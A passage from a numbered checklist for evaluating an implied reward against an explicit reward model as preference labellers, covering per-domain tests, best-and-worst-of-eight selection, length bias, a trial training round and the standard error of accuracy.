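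4. **New prompts.** Test each domain separately, especially code and mathematics. An average can hide a reward that is excellent at one and no better than guessing at another.
5. **Best and worst of eight.** Have each reward pick the best and worst of eight responses, since these picks become the next training pair. Accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't test how a reward handles the extremes.
6. **Length.** Measure accuracy separately on pairs where the better response is shorter. If it is much lower there, try dividing the implied reward by the number of tokens.
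7. **One trial round.** Train one policy on each reward's labels and compare their responses using a judge that took no part in the labelling.

With about 1,000 pairs per test, an accuracy near 65% would have a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. If the implied reward does clearly worse than the explicit reward model on the fresh responses or in the trial round, the explicit model is the safer labeller, even if the two tie on the original held-out pairs.
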